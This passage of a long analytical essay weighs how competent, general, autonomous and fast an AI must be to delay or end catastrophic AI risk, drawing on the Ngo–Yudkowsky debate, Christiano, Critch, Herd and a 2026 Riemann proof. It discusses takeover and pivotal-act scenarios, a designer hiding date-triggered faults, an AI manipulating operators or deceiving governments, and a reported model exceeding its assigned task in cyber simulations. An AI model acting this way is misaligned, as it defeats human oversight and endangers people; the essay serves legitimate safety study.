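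Defenders therefore need some autonomy, but mainly for urgent actions that cause little disruption and are easy to undo. A company could let its AI disconnect single machines and reset passwords, while a person decides whether to shut down a whole service. Employing engineers around the clock would reduce L, so the AI would need to act alone less often. Attackers could exploit these rules by triggering false alarms until the defender had disconnected half of the company's machines.

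The AI must also stay within its permissions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its assigned task in simulated cyber tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company would have good reason to enforce these limits with separate software rather than trust the model to follow them.

Stronger defences can also undermine another way to delay AI development. One of the four scenarios in MIRI's agenda is a "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries slow AI development by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. This works only if security is good enough to keep criminals from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. An AI that made every data centre secure would remove that threat, so governments might need a verified agreement to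 slow development instead.

### The four profiles

The ratings below use three levels. Where parts of a job make very different demands, the table gives each part its own rating.

| Task | Competence | Generality | Autonomy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing and persuading decision-makers | High: bad advice can lead to bad policy | High: nobody can list the questions in advance | Low for advice; high for mass persuasion, where nobody can approve each message | Low for advice; high for mass persuasion, where speed provides the advantage |
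| Verifying limits on chips and training | High: one missed site may defeat a treaty | Medium: several fields, known in advance | Low: people choose visits and responses; higher if the evidence must stay secret | Medium: many records, but usually days to respond |
| Speeding up safety research | High: shared errors can make a dangerous system look safe | Medium for fixing measurable failures; high for choosing problems | Medium: agents can search for days within fixed rules, while people choose problems and judge safety | High: the work has to keep up with capabilities research |
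| Strengthening cyber defences | High: an attacker needs only one way in | Medium: one field, but many kinds of system | Low for repairs; high for urgent actions that are easy to undo | High: attacks are cheap, can run in parallel and may take only hours |

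## What tasks that end the risk require

People can delay uncontrollable AI through many small contributions and discard the ones that fail. Ending the danger permanently is harder to divide into small contributions, because a single hidden project that survives can undo the rest of the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example of a decisive act is releasing tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU in the world. He used it in a September 2021 written debate with AI researcher Richard Ngo about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky said the example illustrates a level of power and is not a plan. Machines released into the open air would meet endless complications, so making them safe would take far more work than necessary. He had another act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but did not name it. Both acts are far outside what politicians would consider, and the GPU example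 lets him discuss the power required without seeming to plan an attack.

The GPU-melting example is limited evidence because the unnamed act may need less autonomy than the GPU-melting machines, and nobody can rate an act they don't know. But any forceful way to stop AI development has to go through similar stages of designing the means, producing them, deploying them worldwide, overcoming the people who resist, and then keeping the danger from coming back.

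### From design to resistance

Nobody can build such machines today, so the AI would have to invent them. Yudkowsky thinks this takes a system noticeably better than people at nanoengineering, or building devices at the scale of molecules. If people were good enough, he would gather the smartest ones and do it without AI. The design must also work outside a laboratory. A machine that identifies GPUs poorly might destroy the electronics in a hospital scanner, so the designer has to know about hospitals as well as chemistry.

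People disagree about how general an AI must be to design nanomachines. Ngo and Yudkowsky compared the task with protein folding, which the narrow system AlphaFold 2 does very well. Yudkowsky said that if nanomachines posed no new kind of problem, a successor to AlphaFold could perhaps design them just as safely. He doubted that, but thought an AI that could do nanoengineering without ever learning the big picture about humans was among the more plausible lucky breaks.

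In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects early AI to do impressive engineering after developers train systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that involve many people at first. People could then review a design piece by piece. An 11% success rate, as in OpenAI's first protein experiment, is fine for designs that people test before using, but not for machines released everywhere at once.

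Production could be very fast. If every machine builds one copy of itself a day, one machine becomes about a billion in 30 days (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion). People could approve each of the 30 doublings as long as the machines stayed in a sealed tank, but the last approval would cover more than 500 million new machines, too many for people to inspect them all.

Copying errors are another reason the task requires extreme competence. Suppose one copy in a billion has a fault that keeps it from stopping replication when ordered. Reaching 2³⁰ machines takes about 1.07 billion copies, so the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − e^(−1.07), or about 66%. In the open air, one faulty machine could keep multiplying. Two independent stopping mechanisms that each fail once in a million copies would cut the chance to about 0.1%, provided that nothing disables both at once.

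Deployment requires the most autonomy. People would give one order, and the machines would then take billions of actions that nobody approved. Wei Dai's low autonomy score for the Pivotal Tool does not count these actions.

However, the AI that designed the machines need not be the one that acts autonomously. Operators could shut it down before releasing the machines, which could be about as sophisticated as a trading algorithm. This would keep the most capable system away from the outside world, but nothing could then adapt if an owner sealed a data centre in a material that the AI hadn't anticipated.

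Owners and governments would certainly respond if a lab tried to restrict the world's computers. Christiano points out that a lab with enough hard power to do this could use the same power to dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see the lab as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over covertly, and how effectively governments would respond.

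Resistance could begin long before the act. Andrew Critch warns in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a lab known to be planning such an act would frighten its rivals into racing to carry out their own. It would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Secrecy might prevent the race, but the AI would then have to help deceive governments as well as defeat them.

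Ending the risk requires broader competence than any other stage, because the AI has to predict what armies, courts and engineers will do. Opponents also determine how quickly decisions must be made. If an air force is preparing to bomb the laboratory that night, the people in charge have hours to decide whether to use force against a state. That is probably the decision they would least want to hand over to the AI.

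An act without nanomachines would go through the same stages, but with much less invention and more monitoring. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024), doubts that an early AGI could build nanomachines if AI improves fairly slowly. The AGI would instead have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage the work, and then monitor everyone to prevent new projects. Herd adds that such an attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and that the people in charge might not dare to try it.

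### Enforcement has no last day

Melting every GPU once would only delay the danger, because factories could make more. Somebody would have to monitor the factories, and whatever chips replaced GPUs, for as long as the danger lasted. Unlike the broomstick in Arbital's example, which is done once the cauldron is full, an enforcer would never be finished, because someone could always start a new project.

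Suppose enforcement has the same independent chance f of failing each year. The chance that it holds for n years is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure each year | Holds for 10 years | Holds for 50 years | Holds for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A system with a 1% yearly failure rate would probably get through a ten-year pause but would probably fail within a century. The real rate would also change over time. It would rise, for example, if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips.

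People could end the job by using the time to make AI safe. Herd hopes that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use their AGI to enforce it. They would then solve *value alignment*, getting an AI to share human values, and hand over control to a sovereign AI. People would enforce the moratorium only until the handover. But the plan would end with the most autonomous system of all, since a sovereign AI acts without anyone's approval.

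#### Can people still decide whom to shut down?

Monitoring every large computer is clearly too much work for people, but they may be able to decide what to do about each alarm. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, someone who works on hardware and software systems sketched a detector for rogue AI that divides the work this way. A group of computers would inspect network traffic and send alarms in a fixed format to a protected central machine. A person would then review every alarm before the system took any action.

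Suppose the detector watches a billion computers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm on a given day. That would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. If each took an hour to review, 125 people working eight-hour days could handle them. Global monitoring could therefore leave the use of force to people, if the detector were that accurate and a rogue AI could do nothing irreversible before people reviewed the alarm.

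Both conditions are doubtful. The same commenter wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour. Another commenter argued that an imprecise detector either shuts down harmless computers or misses rogue systems. A precise one has to recognise new kinds of AI as developers invent them, so somebody must keep updating it, and each update gives attackers another chance to compromise it. Lasting enforcement therefore requires continuing research, which takes more generality than checking for a fixed list of signs.

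### Three months to two years

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, even if many social difficulties were resolved, there would be a period of only three months to two years in which very few groups had AGI. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would scale it up until it destroyed the world. Somebody would have to complete a decisive act before then. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for this estimate, and the range is so wide that it is best read as a guess.

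Christiano agrees that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, or even months. But he doubts that one group would have nanotechnology while everyone else lagged far behind. He thinks that by the time any AI could use nanotechnology to overpower people, other AI systems would already have killed people in "more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. In that case, no group would have the lead that Yudkowsky's act requires.

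If Yudkowsky is right, the window limits human decisions more than it limits the AI. All the human work that has to happen in sequence must fit inside it. If tests, approvals and negotiations take two months, a two-year window leaves 22 months for everything else and a three-month window leaves one, so the rest of the work has to go 22 times as fast in the shorter window. If the human work takes four months, the plan can't fit in the three-month window, however fast the AI is.

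Having more time therefore changes what ending the risk requires. A treaty that kept dangerous AI in a few hands for ten more years would allow time for tests and approvals that Yudkowsky's window is too short for. Also, only the first four stages have to be finished before the window closes. Enforcement has to start by then and continue afterward.

### The AI designs and people carry out the plan

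Ngo suggested an AI that only writes plans for people to review. People would decide whether to build the machines and whether to release them, so the AI would be allowed almost no autonomy.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a superintelligence that designs nanomachines, Yudkowsky argued that it makes little difference to safety whether the system sends DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. In his view, the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. A computer can safely print an instruction to save the world, but the reader then has to work out how. A plan that works has to account for complications that people didn't understand, and it is very dangerous if its outcome differs slightly from the one they hoped for.

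Yudkowsky conceded that a planner which considers only hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build one. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

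The email example is convincing if the person only retypes the design. Testing the design first adds a safeguard, as long as the test can reveal the problem. Christiano argues that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development, and that Yudkowsky is clearly overconfident in denying that people could check such plans.

People could confirm fairly easily that the machines melt GPUs by putting some machines and GPUs in a sealed chamber. Confirming that the machines never do anything else is much harder. By the reasoning used for the physician's 100 acne cases, ruling out a fault rate above one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a fault. A misaligned designer could also make the fault depend on a condition absent from the tests, such as a certain date. A circuit that switches off a chip in response to a signal would be far easier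 to check than a machine that copies itself.

People would also have to carry out the plan quickly enough. Suppose the AI designs a small shutdown device, and technicians must fit it to 50 million AI chips at ten minutes each. That is 8.3 million hours of work, which about 11,600 technicians could finish in 90 eight-hour days. Even the shortest window is long enough for this work if the chips' owners let the technicians in. But if the owners of 1% of the chips refuse, 500,000 chips will remain without the device, however many technicians there are.

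The need for autonomy therefore seems to come mostly from opposition and short deadlines, and less from the size of the job. If governments were willing and had several years, people could make most of the decisions and do much of the work. A single lab that had three months and faced hostile governments would have to hand nearly everything after the design over to AI. The hypothesis that ending the risk requires autonomous action at scale fits the lab's case well, but in the case of willing governments it holds only for the monitoring.

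### The argument that no weak act exists

Even if willing governments could do so much, a modest AI may not be enough to end the risk. Yudkowsky uses the term *pivotal weak act* for an act that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, that people couldn't already do by themselves, and that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. He writes that "nothing like that exists", in a passage that Critch quotes with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

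The argument starts with the staff of other AI projects, who don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. If people could stop these projects without AI, they could do it now. If they can't, the AI has to find a way that people were not close to finding. An AI that can do that is no longer too weak to be dangerous.

Ngo proposed two candidate tasks. The first was to monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI did so little in this plan that people could already try it. The second was to give world leaders arguments or demonstrations frightening enough to make them restrict progress. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation, about the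 worst skill to try to align.

Yudkowsky was open to better candidates, and would have switched at once to any act that needed only a machine-checkable proof of a theorem. It might be possible to build a theorem-proving system without giving it broad abilities. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that people would already have done anything they could do. AI can make a familiar measure affordable without exceeding human ability at any part of it. Suppose inspecting every data centre takes 100,000 inspectors and governments will pay for only 5,000. An AI that does 95% of the work makes the inspections possible, although people could have done each one. Cheaper inspections don't help if governments refuse inspectors on principle, so Yudkowsky's political objection still applies. The argument is strong against an act by one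 lab, which has to defeat its opponents, and weaker against an agreement that governments would like but can't yet afford or verify.

Christiano rejects the search for a single act. Aligned AI could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up the "free energy" (roughly, resources and opportunities that nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. None of these has to be pivotal. Christiano admits that an agreement not to build powerful AI would need a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. But he thinks such an agreement has a much better chance of succeeding than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving, so he finds overwhelming force an odd plan to prefer.

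Christiano's third contribution could end the risk even if somebody could still release a hostile AI, because that AI would find too little free energy to become uncontrollable. Other AI systems would have to keep it that way, possibly for ever, and respond very quickly. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes why they would be at a disadvantage. Defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can break it, and a hostile victory in one domain may be enough to break the whole defence. The post recommends many overlapping layers of protection and concludes that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain.

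### A process spread over many institutions

Critch gives an "AI immune system" as an example of a drastic change that many institutions could make together. The whole internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a *pivotal process* if several states and companies each built a part. Critch leaves open whether the system would be enough to make humanity safe.

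A process like this can happen piece by piece, and it doesn't alarm everybody the way one lab's plan to seize control would. This greatly lowers the requirements for an AI at the resistance stage. Lawyers, diplomats and voters would deal with most objections, and an engineer in each country could approve the equipment installed there.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening than melting GPUs only because it is vague. Some authority would have to operate the pulse devices and monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence that authority would use against countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens.

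These are good questions about enforcement, and spreading construction over many institutions doesn't answer them. They do less damage to the rest of the proposal, because countries that agree to install equipment don't need to be conquered first. The pulse devices are also an unusually violent choice. A treaty could authorise cutting off a suspicious data centre's electricity instead, and reserve force for owners who defied a court.

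Another commenter feared that extra steps and committees would slow down the most careful AI projects until a careless one overtook them. The commenter compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's early ban on Covid tests, which reduced harm from bad tests but caused more harm through a lack of testing. This objection is probably decisive if the window is three months long, since no process across many governments could finish in time, but it is much weaker if people can stretch the window to a decade.

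Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group expects superintelligence to arrive eventually and wants the world to be ready. A delay of about 14 years would be seven times the longest window in Yudkowsky's estimate, and could give a process like Critch's time to work.

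### If nobody carries out a decisive act

Herd describes a risk that arises if the first projects to build AGI keep it obedient but don't stop others from building it. More and more groups would then control an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually somebody would tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever attacked first would probably win.

The risk depends heavily on the number of groups. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that none of five groups gives one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 50 groups, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Enforcement that keeps the number of groups small therefore lowers the risk, even if it doesn't last for ever.

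Commenters disputed the assumption that the first attack wins. One argued that if an AGI can defeat all the others, a pivotal act can't be so difficult, because the attack itself would be one. Herd answered that a successful act can still be very difficult, and might be bloody. Another commenter thought biotechnology came closest to giving attackers such an advantage, and was much less convinced about other fields. A third suggested that more participants could strengthen deterrence, since everybody else could unite against an aggressor. These objections make the 1% figure less alarming, because an order to take over would often fail or never be given. Herd still concluded that a handful of AGI systems under different governments could coexist for a while but not indefinitely.

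Herd reports that Steven Byrnes, who has written about defending the world against out-of-control AGI, reached similar conclusions by considering a different danger. In Byrnes's scenario, a misaligned AGI attacks, for instance by triggering a nuclear war, before people have strengthened their networks and institutions. Herd thinks this is less likely because the first AGIs will mostly follow instructions. If Byrnes is right, though, defenders have to put most protections in place before an attack instead of asking an AI to respond to one. Acting in advance also gives people more time to approve the protections.

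### The stages compared

The ratings below assume an act against resistance within Yudkowsky's window. Where willing governments would change a rating, the table gives both.

| Stage | Competence | Generality | Autonomy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Very high for nanomachines; lower for a shutdown circuit | Medium to high: the design has to work in places the designer has never seen | Low: people can review and test it before anyone builds it | High in a three-month window; medium with years to spare |
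| Production | Very high: one faulty copy may be enough to cause a disaster | Low once the design is finished | Medium: people can approve batches but not single machines | High: output has to be enormous within weeks or months |
| Worldwide deployment | High: mistakes happen everywhere at once | High if conditions vary; lower if owners cooperate | High for self-replicating machines; low if technicians do the work | High: billions of actions in parallel |
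| Overcoming resistance | Very high: the opponents are states | High: military, legal, technical and political | High for one lab acting alone; low if governments negotiate | High: opponents set the deadlines |
| Lasting enforcement | Very high: small yearly risks add up | High: new kinds of AI keep appearing | High for monitoring; low for using force, if alarms can wait for review | High for detection; medium for most responses, with no end date |

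## Whether competence can be had without autonomy

Plans in which an AI does the design and people carry it out need a system that is better than people at science but does little on its own. Operators can always withhold permission to act. It is less clear whether a system that good at science can also lack the *ability* to pursue long plans alone. A gap in the permissions does limited harm if the system lacks that ability, but otherwise the permissions are all that keep it from acting as a capable agent.

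Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in 2021 whether an AI can be competent without being autonomous. They used the word *agentic*, which Ngo explained roughly as having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Being able to pursue goals for that long is a form of autonomy, but it doesn't require large-scale motivations, since a system could work alone for a year without any aim beyond its current instructions. Much of the debate is about whether training for hard intellectual work produces both.

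### Science before power-seeking

Ngo expected AI to far surpass people at understanding the world, and at narrow jobs such as alignment research, before it far surpassed them at seeking power. He based this on differences between how developers train AI and how humans evolved. Evolution did very little to make brains good at science. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment, and their societies rewarded people who gained power. Genes also carry so little knowledge that each child has to relearn what its parents knew, which favoured flexible, self-directed learners. A system trained mainly to predict or answer questions faces none of these pressures, so it could lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals.

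GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, seemed consistent with this. It could do a range of reasoning tasks but drifted off task over longer stretches. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated worlds before they could reason.

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution and AI training differ and, in a broad sense, that an Einstein of science is easier to build than an Einstein of world conquest. But he argued that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. Ngo answered that ignorance also causes the opposite mistake, because people lump together abilities they don't understand. Yudkowsky granted that too. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that sees to hear as well. Ignorance of how the two skills are related therefore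 doesn't favour either side.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky did have a view about what the skills have in common. He described many hard problems as searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. If x is the input, R(x) the result it produces and S the score, the task is to find an x for which

S(R(x)) is high.

For a theorem, x is a list of proof steps, R(x) is what the steps prove, and S is 1 if that is the theorem and 0 otherwise. For a hungry person, x is a series of movements, and S is high if they end in food. If the person starts somewhere else, they still find food, so something in them must be searching for movements that end in a meal. Yudkowsky calls this goal-directed planning consequentialism.

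Yudkowsky argued by analogy that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, because nearly everything it learned applies to both. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. In the same way, he argued, a system that had learned to solve hard problems in a deep way would be close to being able to plan a takeover, even if it had never planned one. He found it plausible that skill could spread from proving theorems to manipulating people, because people prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people.

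Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 showed that abilities spread widely, because it generalised more than the economist Robin Hanson had expected in their earlier debate. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson's view, but thought it was also some evidence against Yudkowsky's, because it could reason without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models bigger wouldn't be enough to produce a true AGI.

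The formula helps show how far the car metaphor applies. A search method may carry over from one problem to another, but R does not. In mathematics, R is a fixed set of rules that a computer can apply, whereas in a takeover it is how armies, banks and engineers respond, which a planner has to learn. The metaphor is therefore much more convincing for a language model trained on a large part of what people have written than for a system trained only on proofs.

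Yudkowsky said he had repeatedly failed to convey the underlying idea and that readers might need exercises to grasp it. He also asked people not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because he argues differently depending on what the other person doubts.

### From theorems to experiments

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that some intellectual work is safer than other work, and the discussion moved through three kinds.

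| Kind of work | What the AI has to do | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that a computer can check | Search for valid steps under fixed rules | Plausibly much easier to make superhuman without making it agentic |
| Analysing data that others collected | Form hypotheses about the real world | More dangerous than mathematics, but maybe less than active science |
| Active science | Also choose experiments by predicting what they will reveal | More dangerous, because choosing experiments is planning |

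To illustrate his concession about theorems, Yudkowsky supposed that aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers that he took to be only slightly beyond human reach. In that case, he saw a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. Developers would train a system on proofs through self-play until it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns. Wide memory and deep search would make up for its poor understanding. Something like the outer program of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, would direct the search, perhaps without any ability to reason about itself.

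The concession is narrow because it assumes that nobody needs the AI to explain its proofs to people. It also covers a system that understands mathematics less deeply than people do, whereas Ngo had in mind one that understands mathematics more deeply but may understand little else. Yudkowsky thought a system as clever as a "village idiot" and trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

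The example of the second kind of work was an AI that examines data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Unlike a theorem prover, it has to model the real world, but it never has to work out how to change anything. A scientist who plans experiments does have to work that out, because a good experiment is an action chosen for its effects.

The treaty inspectors' assistant analyses data that others collected when it compares chip declarations with existing satellite images. It also plans experiments, as when it orders a new night-time image because heat would distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Inspectors could order new images themselves, which would take them some time but leave the assistant with only the analysis, which is safer.

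Yudkowsky objected that the safer kinds of work aren't enough for a pivotal act, an objection he also made to other weak acts. This objection matters much less if the goal is to buy time, because even an assistant that only compares records would be useful for that.

Ngo also doubted that the line between passive and active science was sharp, because an AI might understand cause and effect only a little, and a scientist needs far less influence on the world than a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of either matters less than the facilities needed to have any, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been about as hard as making a million. He could imagine an intermediate case, in which a separate part of the system reasons about causes in a single preprogrammed domain.

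### Keeping a system's attention short

Ngo suggested a way to get scientific work from an AI without long-term planning. Developers could train it on experiments that last hours or days and never reward it for anything longer. It might become excellent at finding patterns in the results and still forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember.

Yudkowsky thought one obvious way to reduce the danger was to limit how much a system attends to at once, raise the limit slowly, and stop as soon as the system could do the job. He didn't think that all the obvious measures together would make a pivotal act safe. He also cautioned that, as he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) and turned out to work on about 4,000. Given that tenfold increase, he wouldn't have been surprised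 by a hundredfold one, though Ngo would have been a little surprised.

An AI trained on one-day projects would stay coherent for ten days if its attention span stretched to ten times the training length, and for more than three months if it stretched to a hundred times. Developers would have to measure the limit, because they couldn't infer it from the length of the training tasks. A system could also get around the limit by saving information about earlier events where it would find it later, such as in a file of notes. Preventing this would make coding agents less useful, because they depend on such notes for long projects.

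### Comparative advantage

In a later discussion Ngo framed the argument in terms of comparative advantage. A highly capable agent might do something terrible when given almost any task, so its behaviour is little evidence of which tasks require agency. Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a particular task would be. Humans took over the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI would be able to prove such theorems before it could take over the world.

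In symbols, let A be an AI's ability and H a person's. The AI has a comparative advantage in science over power-seeking if

A(science) / H(science) > A(power) / H(power)

If an AI is 100 times as good as people at science but only half as good at gaining power, people could probably keep it under control. An AI that is 100 times as good at science and twice as good at gaining power is much more worrying, even though it is also better at science than at gaining power. Ngo acknowledged that at some point systems become general enough to take over easily even if they are better at something else, and that the argument then stops being useful.

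Ngo also listed tasks for testing the claim that hard problems require dangerous agents, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster, through writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and solving the Riemann hypothesis, to curing cancer and taking over the galaxy. The claim is plainly false for chess, and Ngo guessed that it was also false for the Riemann hypothesis. One reader agreed, arguing that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it.

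Another reader was less sure, suggesting that a task's isolation from the rest of the world helps only if the AI is isolated too. A person who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of the chess program Stockfish instead of studying openings. A general AI told to solve a hard mathematical problem might likewise look for money and computers first.

### Hard tasks and goal-directed planning

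Barnett and Gillen, then at MIRI, make a more systematic case for Yudkowsky's side in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They call a task "hard" only if very few of the possible courses of action succeed, people can describe the outcome but not the steps, the work goes beyond what the AI did in training, and it requires many different skills. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

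They argue that only an AI that plans towards outcomes can do such tasks, because nobody can write down the steps in advance. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each of which can turn out in 10 ways. A complete set of instructions would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of outcomes, while a planner that waits to see what happens has to find only 20 responses. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Ngo when he asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Reality is complicated, so a simple goal can require behaviour too complicated for any manageable set of rules to cover.

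Ngo had suggested that a mind might aim at obedience as naturally as at any outcome, but he agreed that rules can't replace planning. Jaan Tallinn, who followed the debate, commented that people accept the loss of competence that comes with rules because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust.

Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal precisely. Let a be an AI's early actions, s the later state of the world, and g whether the AI achieved its goal. The mutual information MI(a; g | s) measures how much the actions reveal about success to someone who already knows the later state. For an outcome goal it is close to zero:

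MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

An observer can tell whether a cancer project succeeded by checking whether the patients are cured, without knowing which experiments led there. But whether an AI kept a rule such as "never lie" depends only on what the AI did, not on what happened later.

By this definition, a theorem prover has an outcome goal, because it doesn't matter how the system finds a valid proof. But the outcome can lie entirely inside a formal system, and the definition doesn't require the prover to have goals involving money, computers or people. The argument therefore shows that hard tasks need some kind of planning, but not how much of the world the plans have to cover. A plan to cure cancer has to cover laboratories and suppliers, but a plan to prove Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't, so including the theorem among the hard tasks makes the category less useful as a warning sign.

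Barnett and Gillen accept that a capable AI can have constraints as well as goals, so it need not pursue its goals by any means necessary. They also accept that AI without these features can safely do some useful work, such as writing fairly simple code, but they don't expect such AI to speed up research dramatically.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if developers can build a highly competent tool, they may not want to. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools which only advise people will lose out to agents that act. One reason is that a person has to read a tool's advice and carry it out, so a company that lets the AI act directly works faster and pays fewer people. The other is that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather, which calculation to run and what to practise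 next will learn more than one that can't.

The second part matters more here because it means agency improves even the work a tool is supposed to do. Barnett and Gillen reach a similar conclusion about science. An AI working at the edge of knowledge needs facts nobody has discovered and skills nobody has invented. If people had to notice each gap and arrange the training to fill it, the work would slow down a lot, so the AI has to direct its own learning.

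They have in mind an AI that speeds up research 30 times. Because the work left to people limits the speedup, people could keep at most 1/30 of the original work, or about 3%. That leaves very little room for people to direct the AI's learning. A group satisfied with a threefold speedup could leave people up to a third of the work.

Gwern's argument is about incentives, which differ between jobs. The incentive to give AI agency should be weakest where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to notice, as with advice on oil wells or accusations that a country has broken a treaty. It should be strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. Treaties and regulators can also change the incentives, but only for the people subject to them.

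### Who steered the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

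*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, which found no errors or hidden assumptions. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. People can therefore be sure that the proof is correct before they know why it works, which is possible in very few other fields.

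Alpöge's own statement makes it fairly clear that Alpöge steered the work. Alpöge chose the problem, which Alpöge had planned since student days to work on eventually, and the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. Alpöge also "guided us to the right situation" in which to try the combination again. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

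One of Claude's suggestions illustrates this. An older argument by the mathematician Stepanov settles a version of the hypothesis for a different number system by using *multiplicity*, roughly how many times an expression equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, a construction that carries functions from one group of symmetries to another. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected that one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and counted tens of such moments.

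Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the timeline in the statement covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the finished result on 16 November. The search began when Alpöge recognised an argument among OpenAI's results as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. Claude then did much of the work that finished it, including work in an area where Alpöge admits to having little mastery.

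The statement has limits as evidence. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and wrote within days of the result, and Claude compiled the timeline. For the parts in which Claude was the expert, Alpöge was paraphrasing a summary and warned that it might make no sense. The account is probably more reliable about the human guidance than about what Claude did. It is also evidence of who supplied the ideas, not of how long Claude worked between messages.

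Two commentators give the human more of the credit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI couldn't have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. Cook (2026) had gone further in July, after Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, he called Claude an inanimate tool, like a piece of chalk in a mathematician's hand. Marcus's point fits the start of the Riemann work well, but Cook's comparison doesn't fit the end, when Claude suggested how long a chain of theta lifts should be.

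### Results with less steering

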